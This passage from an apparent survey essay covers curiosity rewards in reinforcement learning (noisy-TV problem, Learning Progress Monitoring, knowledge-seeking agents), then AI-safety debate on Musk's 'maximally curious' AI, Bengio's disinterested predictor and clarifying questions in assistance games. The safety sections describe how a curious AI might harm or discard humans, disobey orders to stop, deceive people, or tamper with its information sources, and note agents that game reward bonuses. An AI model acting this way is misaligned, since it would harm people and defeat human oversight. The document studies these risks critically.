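The fixed display yields 3 bits at the first look and none after that. The redrawn display produces 3 bits of prediction error at every look, but no information about anything that will still be true at the next one. The difference between the columns is noise, which even an agent that knew all the lasting facts could not predict. The 90% test contains some noise too, because it sometimes indicates the wrong box.

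Rewarding learning progress gives the same result as rewarding information gain. On the fixed display, the error falls from 3 bits to 0 after one look, while on the redrawn display it stays at 3. A novelty reward of 1 for each new pattern gives a result in between. The agent can still get rewards from the redrawn display until it has seen all eight patterns, which takes about 22 looks on average. With an unlimited supply of patterns, the rewards would continue indefinitely.

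The zero for the redrawn display depends on what the agent wants to learn about. If its model treats the current pattern as a hidden state, every look yields 3 bits of information about that state, and the agent is stuck again. Furutanpey and Dustdar therefore reward only information about the rules by which the environment changes. They also subtract a penalty for noise, so that their agent aims to maximise

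information gain − λ × noise

A large penalty can discourage an agent from gathering useful evidence. With λ = 1.2, the 90% test scores 0.51 − 0.56 = −0.05, so the agent would choose not to look at all. Their system reduces this risk by withholding the penalty when the agent can still learn a lot from the states just ahead. They tested it on two 10×10 grids and left detailed comparisons with other methods to later work.

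Solving the noise problem doesn't make curiosity useful for a task. An agent that pursues only information gain still prefers the fixed display to the test, as some of the active inference agents did.

### Playing games without seeing the score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the first large study of agents with no task reward, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games, Super Mario Bros., simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes, and rewarded them only for prediction error. The agents never saw a game's score. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, since an agent rewarded only for staying alive can do well in some games. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start, which they had seen many times and could predict.

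Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, so most of the agents predicted a compressed description of the screen. One version used a description from a network with fixed random weights. Another used inverse dynamics features, which come from a network that learns to infer which action led from one screen to the next. These features emphasise what the agent can control. The agents with random features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 70% of the Atari games, and those with inverse dynamics features did so in 75%.

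In Breakout, knocking out bricks leaves arrangements that are harder to predict, and it also earns points. A curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. when researchers ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel. Two curious agents playing Pong learned to keep the ball in play so long that the game software broke down.

Random play is an easy standard to beat, but the curious agents did worse than random play in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits many games because their designers introduce new things as the player makes progress. The results may therefore not carry over to environments that nobody designed to hold a player's interest.

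The games did not produce the noisy-TV problem, so the researchers built a test for it. They first used a nine-room maze with one reward, placed in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, but agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the reward reliably after much longer training. Inverse dynamics features did not prevent the slowdown, because the agent's own action controlled the source of the noise.

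### Learning Progress Monitoring

One remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues built an agent, AMA, whose network predicts both the next observation and how much randomness to expect in it. AMA's reward is the squared prediction error minus the expected noise. In grid mazes of four and six rooms with a television the agent could control, AMA explored widely, unlike an agent rewarded for prediction error alone. But AMA has to learn how noisy something is before it can ignore the noise.

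Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to learning progress. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error. After a fixed number of steps, the agent updates the dynamics model. It also trains an error model on a queue of recent errors, so that the error model can estimate how badly the *previous* version of the dynamics model would have done after a given observation and action. The reward is

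rⁱ = predicted error of the previous model − actual error of the current model

On a noisy TV, both terms settle at the same level, so the reward averages zero. Where the model is improving, the first term is larger.

The agent could instead keep a copy of the old model and subtract the new model's error from the old model's. Hou and colleagues prove that this difference can be negative even when the agent has gained information, whereas a reward based on an average earlier error is always at least some constant multiple of the gain. This lower limit does not establish their claim that the reward rises with information gain. The theorem also assumes independent, normally distributed noise, and it averages over all the models the agent considered possible, while the error model averages over the recorded errors of one model.

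In one test, an image of a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. A good curiosity reward should fade for both. LPM's reward faded for both after about 150 training steps. AMA's took about 400, and until then it differed between the two kinds of transition. EDT, a method that rewards states far from any the agent has visited in the current episode, kept giving higher rewards for the random images.

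The researchers then counted how many of 2,176 possible states each agent visited in a three-room maze. LPM averaged about 1,348 across three versions, 7.6% more than the next best method. It visited the most states when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing still made random photographs appear (1,340). Without noise, EDT visited the most, with 1,276 compared with about 1,269 for LPM, a figure inferred from LPM's overall average.

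A task called Mountain Car, in which a car moves back and forth in a valley, shows more clearly what LPM gives up. In the noisy version, the agent could take an extra action that replaced its observation with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured the share each agent reached:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
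| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME, another distance-based method | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error with inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but four other methods explored more than LPM when there was no noise. In the noisy version, LPM's lead over ensemble disagreement is smaller than the spread of LPM's results, which was ±14.6 points over five runs.

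On three Atari games, each with and without noise, LPM had the best score in four of the six cases. In Space Invaders, noise lowered LPM's score by 3.9%, while EME's score, the best without noise, fell to zero. LPM also began to score within 20 million steps in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, while the other methods needed at least 40 million to do comparably well.

LPM cannot distinguish randomness from a pattern it cannot yet learn. If the display followed a complicated rule that the network needed thousands of observations to begin learning, early progress would be close to zero and the agent would probably leave, whereas an agent that pursued prediction error would stay. LPM also rewards progress on a useless pattern as much as equal progress on something the task requires.

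### Agents whose whole goal is knowledge

All these rewards approximate a desire for knowledge with quantities that a neural network can compute. More theoretical work defines the ideal, starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI, which no computer can run exactly, considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans for the highest expected reward.

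Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because a teacher has to supply its rewards. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher, since its only goal is to explore its world completely. It plans as AIXI does but computes its own utility. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare three versions:

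Shannon: u = −log ξ(h)

Square: u = −ξ(h)

KL: u = H(w) − H(w′)

Here ξ(h) is the probability of the agent's history h under all its hypotheses combined. H(w) and H(w′) are the entropies of its belief about which hypothesis is true, before and after the latest observation.

The Shannon and Square agents are *entropy-seeking*, because they prefer histories they considered improbable. In a deterministic world, this amounts to seeking knowledge, because each hypothesis predicts exactly one outcome for each action, and the agent can be uncertain about the outcome only if it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. In a random world, an outcome can also be improbable under the true hypothesis, so the agent may become "hooked on noise". The KL agent is *information-seeking* and values only the change in its beliefs.

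The Shannon agent expects 3 from the redrawn display and 0.98 from the 90% test, so it prefers the display. The Square agent also prefers the display, since it expects −0.125 from the display and −0.51 from the test. The KL agent expects 0 from the display and 0.51 from the test, so it takes the test.

Aslanides and colleagues ran approximate versions of all three agents in a 10×10 grid maze with a tile that gave a reward at random, with probability 3/4. Some of the agents knew the layout and were uncertain only about where this tile was. Once they found it, its rewards were the only unpredictable thing left, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed there. The KL agent had nothing more to learn and wandered at random, so it explored slightly more. When the agents also had to learn the layout, the KL agent explored far more than the others. In one run, it found the tile early, ignored the reward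 and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440.

Orseau proved that the original agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its expected success at its own goal eventually approaches the best possible. The proof holds for certain horizon functions, which set how far ahead the agent plans. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the theory to random worlds with the KL agent. It shows that this agent does not treat noise as information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. These results require a countable set of hypotheses (one that could be arranged in a numbered list) that includes the true environment.

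A knowledge-seeking agent can also help one that wants reward. AIXI may stop exploring too early and settle for a poor source of reward for ever. Aslanides and colleagues describe a variant called BayesExp, which follows the KL agent's plan for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. If the threshold falls to zero over time and each burst of exploration lasts long enough, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal:

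(1/n) Σₜ [V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ)] → 0

V* is the most reward an agent could expect from that point on, and V is what BayesExp can expect. The average gap between them shrinks to zero over time, though the gap at any one point may still be large. This guarantee concerns the distant future. Thompson sampling has the same guarantee, but it did worse than an agent modelled on AIXI in the grid experiments, partly because neither agent could plan more than a few steps ahead.

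### Bonuses as estimates of the value of information

BayesExp needs a separate rule for when to explore because information gain has no fixed value in terms of reward. Lidayan and colleagues treat intrinsic rewards as rough estimates of that value. They model learning as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). The agent's state consists of its physical situation s and its history h, which includes everything it has observed. Learning something therefore moves the agent to a different state, which may be more valuable.

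One example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating earns a reward of 21 per step. Moving to or from a nearby bush subtracts 5. There is a 0.1 probability that the bush has food, which would earn 150 per step; otherwise it earns nothing. If each step counts for 95% as much as the one before, staying on the weed is worth 420, while trying the bush and returning if there is no food is worth 600. Many common learning algorithms never try the bush because they choose as though their beliefs will never change, and so calculate only the value of moving there and staying, which is 280. A bonus for visiting new places can correct this mistake.

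Lidayan and colleagues divide the value V of a state into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

where h₀ is the history at the start. The part in brackets is the value of the information collected so far. The other part is the value of opportunity, which is what the situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. In the two-box problem, the value of opportunity is 6. If the 90% test indicates L, the agent's expected winnings rise to 9.31, so the information is worth 3.31. If it indicates R, they rise to 8.57 and the information is worth 2.57. Weighted by their probabilities, the two average 3, the same expected value that Raiffa and Schlaifer's method reaches from 0 and 7.14.

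An intrinsic reward goes wrong when it is a poor guide to these values. Prediction error is a good guide if the agent can usually learn something useful from unpredictable things, and information gain is a good guide if most facts about the environment matter to the task. Other bonuses, such as a penalty for surprise, concern the value of opportunity. This penalty can keep a driverless taxi away from erratic traffic even if the taxi has never had an accident. It might also make the taxi avoid Times Square because of the changing advertisements, and in a safe environment it can leave an agent staring at a blank wall.

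A bonus may distract an agent temporarily or permanently. To rule out permanent distraction, Lidayan and colleagues extend a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. The bonus for a step that changes the history from h to h′ must have the form

F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

where γ is the discount factor and the potential φ can be any measure of how desirable a history is. The agent receives a bonus when the potential rises and gives it back when the potential falls. Over a whole run, each intermediate potential enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only −φ(h₀) remains, which is the same whatever the agent does.

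In the two-box problem, a designer could add a reward of 2 for each bit the agent learns from its one look. The fixed display would then bring an average of 6 + 6 = 12 and the test 9 + 1.02 = 10.02, so the agent would choose the display. If the designer instead uses the same amounts as potentials, ignores discounting and resets the potential to zero when the agent opens a box, the agent loses the 6 or the 1.02. The averages return to 6 for the display and 9 for the test, so the agent chooses the test.

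Lidayan and colleagues prove that every bonus of this form leaves the best way of learning unchanged, and that any other bonus changes it in at least one possible environment. The theorem applies when a designer trains whole learning algorithms and judges each by how much reward it collects while it learns.

For an ordinary algorithm, which looks for a fixed policy that depends only on the current situation, the potential must also have an upper limit and never fall. The remaining bonus then shrinks towards zero, so after some point, any policy that maximises the total reward is as close as one likes to the best policy for the task. The proof also requires every episode to have the same length, or the agent to receive any outstanding bonus when an episode ends early.

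The number of different states visited meets these conditions in a finite world, but prediction error does not, because it rises when the agent turns to a noisy TV and falls when it turns away. In a small simulation with eight states, a TV near the start and a reward at the far end, an agent with a large prediction-error bonus stayed in front of the TV and received almost no reward. A second version of the agent used two potentials instead of the bonus. One measured how unfamiliar the current state was to a fixed model, and the other recorded the best accuracy the agent's predictions had reached on a fixed set of transitions. This version found the reward sooner than an agent without a bonus, and it did not get stuck.

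A harmless bonus may still be unhelpful. In the paper's version of Mountain Car, the car had to climb one slope to gain enough speed for the other. When the agent was rewarded directly for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the reward. Using the current distance as a potential fixed this, but learning sped up only when the potential was the greatest distance reached so far. The theorem also doesn't limit how long a bonus can distract the agent. An environment full of learnable but irrelevant facts could meet every condition and still occupy the agent for longer than its designer can wait.

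### When curiosity helps a task

Curiosity is most useful when task rewards are so rare that the agent would otherwise not find them, as in the nine-room maze. Burda and colleagues also added a small curiosity reward, without adjusting its weight, to five Atari games with infrequent rewards, and it improved the score in four. They expect little benefit when the task reward is frequent enough to guide the agent at every step. An agent whose plans already account for what it will learn does not need a curiosity reward.

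A curiosity bonus competes with a task when the agent can keep earning the bonus by doing something else. Lidayan and colleagues gave agents a choice of 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. An agent with a bonus for varying its recent choices found the right lever but kept leaving it to pull others. An agent whose bonus was a potential based on the number of levers tried so far also explored more than an agent with no bonus, but then stayed with the rewarding lever.

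Exploration can also be dangerous. Hou and colleagues tested agents in a grid where they had to explore to reach the goal but could die by stepping into lava. LPM and a method based on prediction error did about equally well, and much better than the other methods. LPM's resistance to noise gave it no clear advantage, because a curiosity reward unaffected by random pictures can still lead an agent into danger.

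The case for learning things with no immediate use, such as the pattern on the display, is stronger when nobody has chosen the task yet. Burda and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea by training agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then moving them to other levels. On a similar level, these agents explored better than agents that started from scratch. On a level with night-time colours, only agents with inverse dynamics features kept an advantage, and it was smaller. Because curiosity was still the agents' goal on the new levels, the experiment tested whether practice improved their exploration, and it remains uncertain how much that practice would have helped with a task set by someone else.

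## Whether an agent must be curious in order to learn

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that a capable learner doesn't have to be curious. The opposite might seem true because agents with a curiosity reward found things that agents without one missed.

### Behaving curiously without a drive

Soares often meets people who expect an advanced AI to be curious "just like us", because they think a mind that isn't curious can't learn. He thinks they confuse three things that the word covers. The first is the value people place on curiosity, which they enjoy and care about for its own sake. The second is the drive evolution gave them, which made their ancestors behave in useful ways. The third is the behaviour of noticing a surprise and attending to it until an explanation turns up. An agent with difficult goals needs the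 behaviour, but it could behave that way without having the drive or caring about curiosity.

He draws a parallel with survival. A robot that has to fetch coffee will fail if a truck hits it. It can work this out and reject any plan that involves walking in front of trucks, even if it has no fear of death. The agent in the tiger problem likewise listened without any built-in desire for information.

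Soares argues only that the usefulness of curious behaviour is no evidence that a system will value curiosity. He doesn't predict that AI systems will lack anything like a drive.

One reader replied that a superintelligent planner could work out when to investigate, but that somebody has to train it first. A curiosity drive adds to the reward signal, so a learner can improve through free play. The reader therefore expects powerful AI systems to have such drives unless their developers make some effort to avoid them. In the nine-room maze, only agents with a curiosity reward learned to reach the goal, which supports this reply.

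If developers do train an agent with a curiosity drive, the drive might persist after it has served its purpose. Another reader of the essay would rather not die, but he cares little about spreading his genes and would not accept death in exchange for a million offspring. Evolution made him averse to death because this helped his ancestors reproduce, but he values staying alive for its own sake. A trained network could accidentally come to value curiosity for its own sake too, and Soares's argument doesn't rule this out.

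### Pooled experience instead of curiosity

A longer reply to the essay goes further than Soares and argues that artificial agents may not need much curiosity, even as behaviour. Curiosity is useful only if the environment contains novelty that evolution or training could not prepare the agent for, but not so much that lessons are useless by the next day. The agent must also be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the learning to be worth the effort. Plants don't meet these conditions, and old animals meet them less well than young ones.

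Many of the conditions that call for curiosity come from having a body and a brain that cannot be copied. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing because it cannot inherit what an adult cat has learned. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and would need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its own body. Robots can also pool their experience, practise in simulation, and learn from vast amounts of video of people doing things, including foolish stunts. Individual robots might then seem the opposite of curious. Each would commit to one hypothesis about the world and act on it until the robot succeeded or was destroyed, and a central model would learn from the outcome.

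A fleet of robots can explore even if no single robot does, but it can still explore badly. If each robot picks a hypothesis in proportion to its probability and acts as if it were true, the fleet is using Thompson sampling, and no robot will ever try an action that only reveals which other action is best. With 1,000 candidate actions and ten robots trying different ones, finding the best action would take about 50 rounds on average, even though a single try of the revealing action would identify it. Recordings of humans are also limited, because they cover only what people have already tried.

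### When each kind of agent stops

AIXI, the ideal reward-maximising agent, has no term for curiosity in its objective. It explores early on because reducing its uncertainty raises the reward it expects later, and once it is certain enough, it "naturally stops exploring" (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). A bonus for novelty or unpredictability has no such built-in stopping point.

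The two-box example shows when the agent should stop testing. Suppose it can repeat the 90% test, with independent errors, at a cost of 1 each time. The first test is worth 3. If it indicates L, the agent becomes 93% sure of L. A second test that indicated R would only bring it back to 60%, and it would still open L, so the second test on its own is worth nothing. If the first test indicates R, a second is worth 0.43, which is less than it costs. Planning longer runs of tests doesn't change the decision at this cost. The agent therefore takes one test and opens the box it indicates, which is the wrong one a tenth of the time.

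Now suppose the agent's only goal is to know where the prize is. The second test yields 0.21 bits on average, and later tests yield less. But each test can err, so the agent never becomes completely certain and can always expect to learn more from another test. It has no reason to stop because of the cost unless paying it would make it harder to learn something else.

Designers can also combine the two goals, and the exchange rate between them then determines when the agent stops testing. With a bonus of 10 per bit, the agent would pay for the second test after either result of the first, even though the second test would not raise its expected winnings enough to cover the cost.

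An agent can stop exploring too early, which is why BayesExp adds bursts of exploration. The best case for a curiosity drive comes from possibilities the agent has never considered, such as opening a drawer. A general preference for novelty might lead the agent to open the drawer, even though it could not have estimated the value of doing so.

An open-ended goal complicates the comparison, because knowledge may stay useful for as long as the goal lasts. How long the agent keeps investigating depends on what is open-ended. Suppose the agent must choose one box and keep it for 100 days. A new prize of 10 appears in the same place every day, and the agent sees its winnings only at the end. With a hundred times as much at stake, it will test for longer, but it will still stop. By the time L is ahead by three results, or R by four, even certainty would add less than the cost of one more test.

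However, if someone hides the prize again every morning, the test is worth running every morning, and the agent never stops testing for good. The same is true of a goal with no limit, such as making energy ever cheaper, if there is always a better method to find. The qualification is therefore correct for changing worlds and for goals that can never be completed, though even then the agent would never give up anything to see the display.

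Genewein and colleagues note that a task of unlimited length has no uniquely correct way to weigh near rewards against distant ones, so a designer must choose one. That choice affects how long the agent investigates, so the amount of investigation is poor evidence of whether the agent values knowledge for its own sake. It would be better evidence if the agent gave up reward to get answers it could not use, as the monkeys did when they gave up juice to learn what reward was coming.

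### The maximally curious AI

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way of making AI safe. When he launched his company xAI in 2023, he wanted its AI to be "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking", and he expected such a system to favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes these remarks and Musk's reasons for not programming morality into the AI instead. Musk argued that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and he feared that a system built around a moral rule could easily flip into its opposite.

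Musk and xAI have kept to the idea. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator* reports that in January 2026 Musk described the goals of Grok, xAI's chatbot, as eternal curiosity about deeper truth and an appreciation of beauty. The announcement of xAI's merger with SpaceX gave the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (Fortune, 2026).

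Musk made his fullest argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to exist and be curious, so it will want intelligence to spread and last. It will also want to see how humanity's future turns out, because that future is part of what it wants to understand. Getting rid of humans, he argued, would free up only enough resources for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned from humans. In October he still expected a curious AI to regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen, according to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese version of an interview with Walter Isaacson.

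Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely fare well. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest because simulation took fewer resources. Even if it began by studying how people flourish, it would eventually learn enough about that and turn to something else.

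The curiosity rewards that researchers have built support his view. A reward for information gain would fade as the AI learned about people, just as it did with the fixed display. This would take far longer with people, who keep doing new things, but they would have to remain a better source of information than anything else the AI could make from the same resources. An AI rewarded for prediction error would prefer a noisy TV to people.

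Musk's point about resources is stronger than his point about interest. If preserving humanity takes few resources and its loss would be irreversible, an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want to study has a reason to preserve it. But the agent might only need to keep frozen specimens, detailed records or a small captive population. When Patel asked whether people were the most interesting use an AI could make of their atoms, Musk answered that they were more interesting than rocks, and than many copies of the same robot. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the AI could make its robots different from one another, and that the question of where humanity is going is easiest to answer if humanity is going nowhere.

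Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Training rewards behaviour, and many goals produce the same behaviour. An AI that earned its rewards by exploring Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune might have learned to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. It could achieve that perfectly by emptying the solar system. Alexander accepts that other goals are just as hard to install, but he thinks a mistake with this one would be harder to undo. The owner of an AI that follows orders can tell it to be curious, and can tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. An AI that is curious above all else has no reason to obey an order to stop.

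Seeking the truth doesn't make an AI care about people either. Patel pointed out that physicists made real discoveries under the Soviet and Nazi governments. Musk replied that those physicists were stuck in those systems, and that a rocket design has to work whatever anyone believes. Patel answered that an AI could be right about the physics and still deceive people about what it had done. In the same conversation, Musk conceded that the good outcome was a matter of "only probabilities", compared humanity's position to that of chimpanzees in protected zones, and said he did not expect people to control anything vastly more intelligent than they are.

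### A predictor with no stake in outcomes

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants the benefits of a truthful AI without giving it any goal that its answers could serve. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data. Most of the text in that data is labelled as a claim somebody made, so the system learns that an author wrote X and has to infer whether X is true. This is meant to let it learn about human ambitions and lies without imitating them.

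The central requirement is that training be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that no part of it may reward or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its predictions. The predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, but it gains nothing from one effect occurring rather than another. It also doesn't seek information. People may later record what happened and use that record in a new round of training, but the current predictor does not choose what they collect. In this setup, even the curious behaviour that Soares thought necessary happens outside the learner.

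The safety argument is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors that fit the training objective equally well, taken across every level of fit and before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

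Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times, in a coordinated way. For illustration, if a harm required ten such errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all ten occurring would be one in ten billion. They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harm.

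The result of that calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. A single hidden goal in the network could produce all ten errors at once, and the argument then depends on training rarely producing such a goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the goal would earn no reward, and that the system must state much of its reasoning in statements whose probabilities have to be consistent. They acknowledge that a network might also encode beliefs it cannot express in words. Their paper specifies what the data labelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, so nobody can yet measure R or C in a complete system.

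The argument also assumes that nobody has slanted the data or the system's initial assumptions towards a harmful result. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, or show that the data contain enough information to recognise every hazard.

A predictor that doesn't seek information could still help people seek it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper by Bengio and others, proposes a separate network that suggests experiments. The network suggests an experiment more often if the result is likely to reveal more about which theory is right.

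A network can learn to estimate this information gain from imagined experiments alone. The system draws a theory from its current beliefs, draws an outcome that the theory predicts, and calculates how much more probable that outcome is under the theory than under its current beliefs as a whole. A guardrail, which is a copy of the predictor that estimates the probability of harm, removes any suggested experiments that look dangerous or unethical before people carry out the rest.

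As in active inference, how informative an experiment is depends on what the theories are about. If they cover the display's pattern as well as the prize, a network that suggests experiments in proportion to their information gain will choose the display over the 90% test 85% of the time. The choice of theories therefore reintroduces a goal. The 2025 paper also warns that a system designing experiments might look for ways to tamper with the sources of its information gain. It suggests posing a hypothetical problem in which the AI's own computations are outside the world being studied. The later bound applies only to the predictor, not to a separate network that learns by being rewarded for information gain.

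Critics object that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A network that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player once someone connects it to a board and always plays the move it grades highest. The 2025 paper describes a general method in which someone repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the results in the next question. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantee doesn't prevent this.

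The distinction between predictor and agent still matters somewhat. An agent chooses its output to achieve its goal, so it may change its plan to get around a user's precautions, whereas an honest predictor doesn't adapt its estimates to defeat them. If a user builds an agent around the predictor, the goal is in the user's own program, where others can inspect or delete it. Self-fulfilling predictions are an exception. A forecast that a bank will fail might cause the failure, while a forecast that it will survive might save it, so either could prove accurate and accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to a separate program with explicit rules that people can audit.

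None of this restrains someone who wants an agent and doesn't care whether it is safe. For that case, the 2025 paper proposes a guardrail at least as capable as the system it checks, and says technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties.

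## When a language-model agent should ask a person

An agent that works from a written request often doesn't know exactly what the person wants, unlike the coffee-fetching robot in Soares's essay, which knew what it had to fetch. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the example of a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the budget, the departure time and whether the traveller minds a layover. The agent can search every airline and still not know which flight to buy. The traveller could tell it, but answering takes time and patience, so the agent has to decide whether to ask.

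### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model of a person and an agent who share a goal that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described such games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapt the model to conversation. Both players receive the same reward:

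reward = G(s, θ) − C

Here θ is the person's intent, and G(s, θ) measures how well the final state s serves that intent. C is the burden on the person of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong result. The agent holds a belief about θ and revises it as the person speaks and acts. Once a designer fixes a model of how the person behaves, the game becomes a POMDP in which the intent is a hidden part of the state. Asking a question is then another information-seeking action, and the agent can value it with the usual value-of-information formula. Because the goal is shared, the agent has no reason in this model to use a question to steer the person.

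Most chatbots learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce more of the responses that people rate highly. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that rewarding single responses this way discourages a model from asking clarifying questions or hedging. In an assistance game, by contrast, the agent benefits from asking a question whenever the answer leads to a better final result.

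People can also reveal what they want without being asked. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which the person picks actions that show the goal and the robot interprets them as chosen for that purpose. The robot then learns the goal from a single action, even if several actions would have served the task equally well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a harder case, in which the two players have no common language and must learn to communicate by observing each other over many rounds.

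### Final actions and cheap corrections

Suppose an agent can read a request in two ways. It assigns probability 0.6 to the person wanting A and 0.4 to the person wanting B. The right action gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one gives 0. This is the two-box problem again, except that the agent can ask someone who knows where the prize is and will answer truthfully.

If the action is final, asking raises the expected reward from 6 to 10, as perfect information about the prize did, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is below 4.

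Now suppose the person can reject a wrong result and get the right one, which lowers the payoff by 1 in total. Doing A at once earns 10 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4, or 9.6 on average. Asking first is worthwhile only if it lowers the payoff by less than 0.4. If it lowers the payoff by 0.5, the agent should ask before sending an email but not before drafting one.

In both cases, the limit is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause, which is 0.4 × 10 = 4 or 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The rule is this simple because there are only two possible intents and the person's answer always identifies the right one.

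An agent that is certain what a person wants sees no value in asking, though it may still need permission to act. If the agent is right, it loses nothing by not asking. But suppose it gives interpretation A a probability of 0.95, when people who write such requests want A only 60% of the time. If the right final action earns 10 points, the wrong one earns none, and asking deducts 1, the agent values the question at 0.5 points and doesn't ask. It then earns 6 points on average, when asking would have earned 9. Overconfidence thus makes an agent more likely to act wrongly and less likely to ask the question that would have prevented the mistake.

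### How REVOIR chooses

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure called REVOIR, which runs on an existing language model without further training. One request they discuss is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The answer is Edmund Gwenn for the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake.

REVOIR first has the model list up to five candidate intents and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. It then divides each score by the total and uses the results as its belief. If the two films were the only candidates and scored 9 and 6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

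Next, to estimate the value of acting, the model drafts an answer and rates it against each candidate intent. If "Edmund Gwenn" rates 1 for a user who means the 1947 film and 0 for one who means the remake, answering now has a value of 0.6.

It then estimates the value of asking. The model proposes five questions and, for each one, writes the reply a user with each candidate intent would give. After each simulated reply, it revises the belief, drafts a new answer and rates it. Each question's value is the weighted average of these ratings minus a penalty for the exchange. Asking which film the user means leads to a rating of 1 in either case, so that question's value is 1 before the penalty.

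The penalty for a message depends on its length. The designer sets a budget, such as 100 words for each agent message and 50 for each user message. A message within its budget has no penalty, and one twice as long as its budget has a penalty of 1. Here the question is short, so asking is worth 1 and answering now is worth 0.6. REVOIR asks, reads the user's real reply and starts again from the list of intents.

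If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR includes the expected reward after a correction in the value of acting. It estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the largest weight, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If a short correction leads to the right answer, acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Asking is no longer better, so REVOIR answers at once.

This calculation counts only the words in a correction as a loss to the user. A user who had already repeated the wrong actor's name in a pub quiz would have lost more. The cost function can include such losses, but the designer has to add them.

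A list of five intents also brings back the drawer problem, because the list may omit what the user means. If the user means a 1973 television version that isn't on the list, REVOIR assigns no value to a question that would reveal this. REVOIR does have one advantage over strict Bayesian updating. It revises the list after every message, so an unexpected reply can add an intent that previously had no weight. But the agent gets such a reply only if it asks something or the user corrects it.

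### Testing REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. Another language model simulated the user, and a judging model scored each final answer from 0 to 1. The agent's first answer was final in one version, while the simulated user could correct the agent up to five times in the other.

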